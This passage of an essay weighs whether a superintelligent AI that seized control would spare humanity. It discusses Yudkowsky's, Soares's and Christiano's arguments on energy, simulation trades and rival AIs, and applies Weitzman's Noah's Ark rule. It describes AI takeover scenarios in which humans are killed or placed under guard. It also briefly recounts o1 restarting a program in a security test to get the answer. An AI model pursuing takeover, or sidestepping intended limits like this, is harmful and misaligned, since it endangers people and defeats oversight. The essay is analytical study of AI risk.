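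This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system, but it assumes that the greater mind has a use for all the sunlight. A mind that wanted only a few gigawatts would never build the collectors. Yudkowsky replies that companies will keep replacing easygoing AIs with more persistent ones, because persistence solves hard problems and earns money. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a way to restart the program and made it print the answer. That shows persistence at a task someone had set, but it doesn't show that an AI would want unlimited energy. If several AIs exist, though, just one that wants unlimited energy is enough for Earth to lose its light, unless the others stop it.

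Keeping people alive would also take much less energy than keeping Earth as it is. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of the rest warms the planet and sustains its forests, oceans and weather. A mind that cared only about keeping us alive could house us indoors, make our food in factories, and use nearly all of that sunlight for other things.

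### How much concern would be enough

If keeping us would take so few resources, a greater mind would need to care about us only a little to do it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People routinely spend much larger shares on goals that matter little to them, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in.

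Christiano thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy, and that it could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. He can imagine someone putting the chance of such concern at 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent. He also points out that a slight dislike of us would be just as decisive. Overall, he thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not to kill billions of people.

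Soares answered that his essay was about an AI with no concern for us. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of us, just as people who set out to preserve nature might remake it to end the suffering of wild animals. He doesn't count being replaced by such an imitation as survival. In the essay, he writes that making an AI care about us even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good values.

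A calculation shows where they differ. Suppose using all the Sun's energy is worth a billion units to the greater mind, and that value rises in proportion to energy. It would then lose 0.45 units by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, so if our survival is worth 1 unit to it, the mind gains 0.55 by sparing us. Now suppose it could build an imitation of us that gave it 99 per cent of the value for 1 per cent of the energy. It would gain about 0.99 units from the imitation, so it would choose that over sparing us.

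For the mind to keep us instead of the imitation, it would have to value our survival at about 45 units, so that the missing 1 per cent was worth more than the energy saved. That is still less than a twenty-millionth of everything the mind values. Imperfect imitations therefore don't refute Christiano, because a slight concern for the original would still be enough. But if the mind liked the imitation better, as Soares expects, it wouldn't keep us however little energy we used. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the mind would like, and hardly at all about how much energy we use.

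Christiano also suggested a trade that doesn't require us to be alive and useful when the AI takes over. People who kept control of their own AIs might simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that spared it. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't being tested. If it puts the chance of a test at one in a million, and the reward for passing is a thousandth of the Sun's energy, the expected reward is a billionth of the Sun's energy, about twice what the AI would give up by sparing us.

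This resembles Hanson's advice to people who may be living in a simulation, except that here the AI has to please the simulators. It has a similar weakness, since the AI would also have to consider simulators who rewarded something else. Soares finds such arguments implausible, though he allows that humanity might get something, such as a spare asteroid or a place in an alien zoo.

### Delay and possible rivals

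Sparing humans would take more than a continuing share of sunlight. A greater mind might also have to build more slowly, because rapid industrial growth could make Earth too hot or too polluted for people. Soares says the extra speed could be valuable because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach, so a mind that sets out sooner can reach more of them. He also mentions the energy in living things, estimating from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

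Neither amount is large compared with what such a mind would eventually have. By Soares's figure, burning all the life on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun gives out in half a millisecond. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth liveable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If galaxies pass out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose roughly one in a hundred billion of them, which is less than the share of sunlight we use.

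Delay would be a much bigger disadvantage to the AI if it had a competitor. Suppose two AIs start with equal amounts of industry, each doubling every ten days, and one of them pauses for a month to protect us. The other will then have eight times as much. Christiano thought a conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would shorten or prevent such a race and, in this respect, be better for us.

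We could also create a competitor ourselves. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking us apart would be easier than watching us closely enough to stop it. Suppose leaving us alone carries a one in a million chance of a rival that takes half of everything. The superintelligence's expected loss is then one part in two million, about a thousand times what it would lose by leaving us our sunlight.

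Christiano replied that a powerful AI could guard against this with less than a trillionth of its resources, reducing the chance of serious trouble from us to below one in a billion. In the same example, the expected loss would then be about equal to what the AI gives up by leaving us our sunlight. Another commenter added that several AI guards for every human would need few resources compared with feeding the humans. These replies are convincing for an AI that has already won control. A weaker one, still fighting for it, might not have enough resources for the guards or be able to trust them to work. The people it spared would live under permanent supervision, since the guards would be there to prevent them from ever building another AI.

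### Room on the ark

Suppose that a greater mind does put some value on us, but has many other things to preserve. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a similar choice in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), where a Noah with limited space has to decide which species to take on board. Weitzman's rule ranks each species by

(*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* ÷ *C*

*D* is how distinctive the species is, meaning how much would be lost that no other species has. *U* is how useful or enjoyable it is in itself. Δ*P* is the increase in its chance of survival if it is protected, and *C* is the cost of protecting it. Noah takes the species with the highest scores until the ark is full.

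The table applies the rule to humanity with two sets of invented numbers. One unit of cost is what the greater mind gives up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Its other projects yield 10 units of value per unit of cost, so we need a score above 10.

| | A mind that knows little about us | A mind with a detailed record of us |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness, *D* | 40 | 0.4 |
| Usefulness, *U* | 2 | 2 |
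| Gain in survival chance, Δ*P* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost, *C* | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 21 | 1.2 |

In the first column, the mind has just found us and thinks we have an even chance of surviving without help. In the second, it has already recorded 99 per cent of what is distinctive about us. We would certainly die without its protection, because it would take all our sunlight, and it also spends resources on guards.

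Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter. If the first mind has to provide guards, our score falls to 10.5, which is just enough. If we would certainly die without its help, the score rises to 42. But if it gets a detailed record of us, the score drops to 1.2. The second mind would still reject us if it didn't have to provide guards, with a score of 2.4, but it would keep us if its record were worthless, with a score of 21. With these numbers, the decision depends mainly on whether a record can replace living people. A mind that wanted to see our actual future, as Musk hopes, would consider a record a poor replacement and might well give up a few extra robots to keep us.

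Cost could matter as much if it varied more. The chance of survival can't rise by more than 1, but cost has no such limit. If protecting us meant falling behind in a war with another AI, *C* might be 1,000 instead of 1, and the first mind's score would drop from 21 to 0.021.

A lower cost would not necessarily help the people now alive. Suppose the first mind keeps only a few hundred people, enough for the species to continue. If this halves our distinctiveness but cuts the cost to a thousandth, the score rises from 21 to 11,000. Weitzman's rule is about saving species, so the small colony would rank higher under it, and the other eight billion people would carry no weight.
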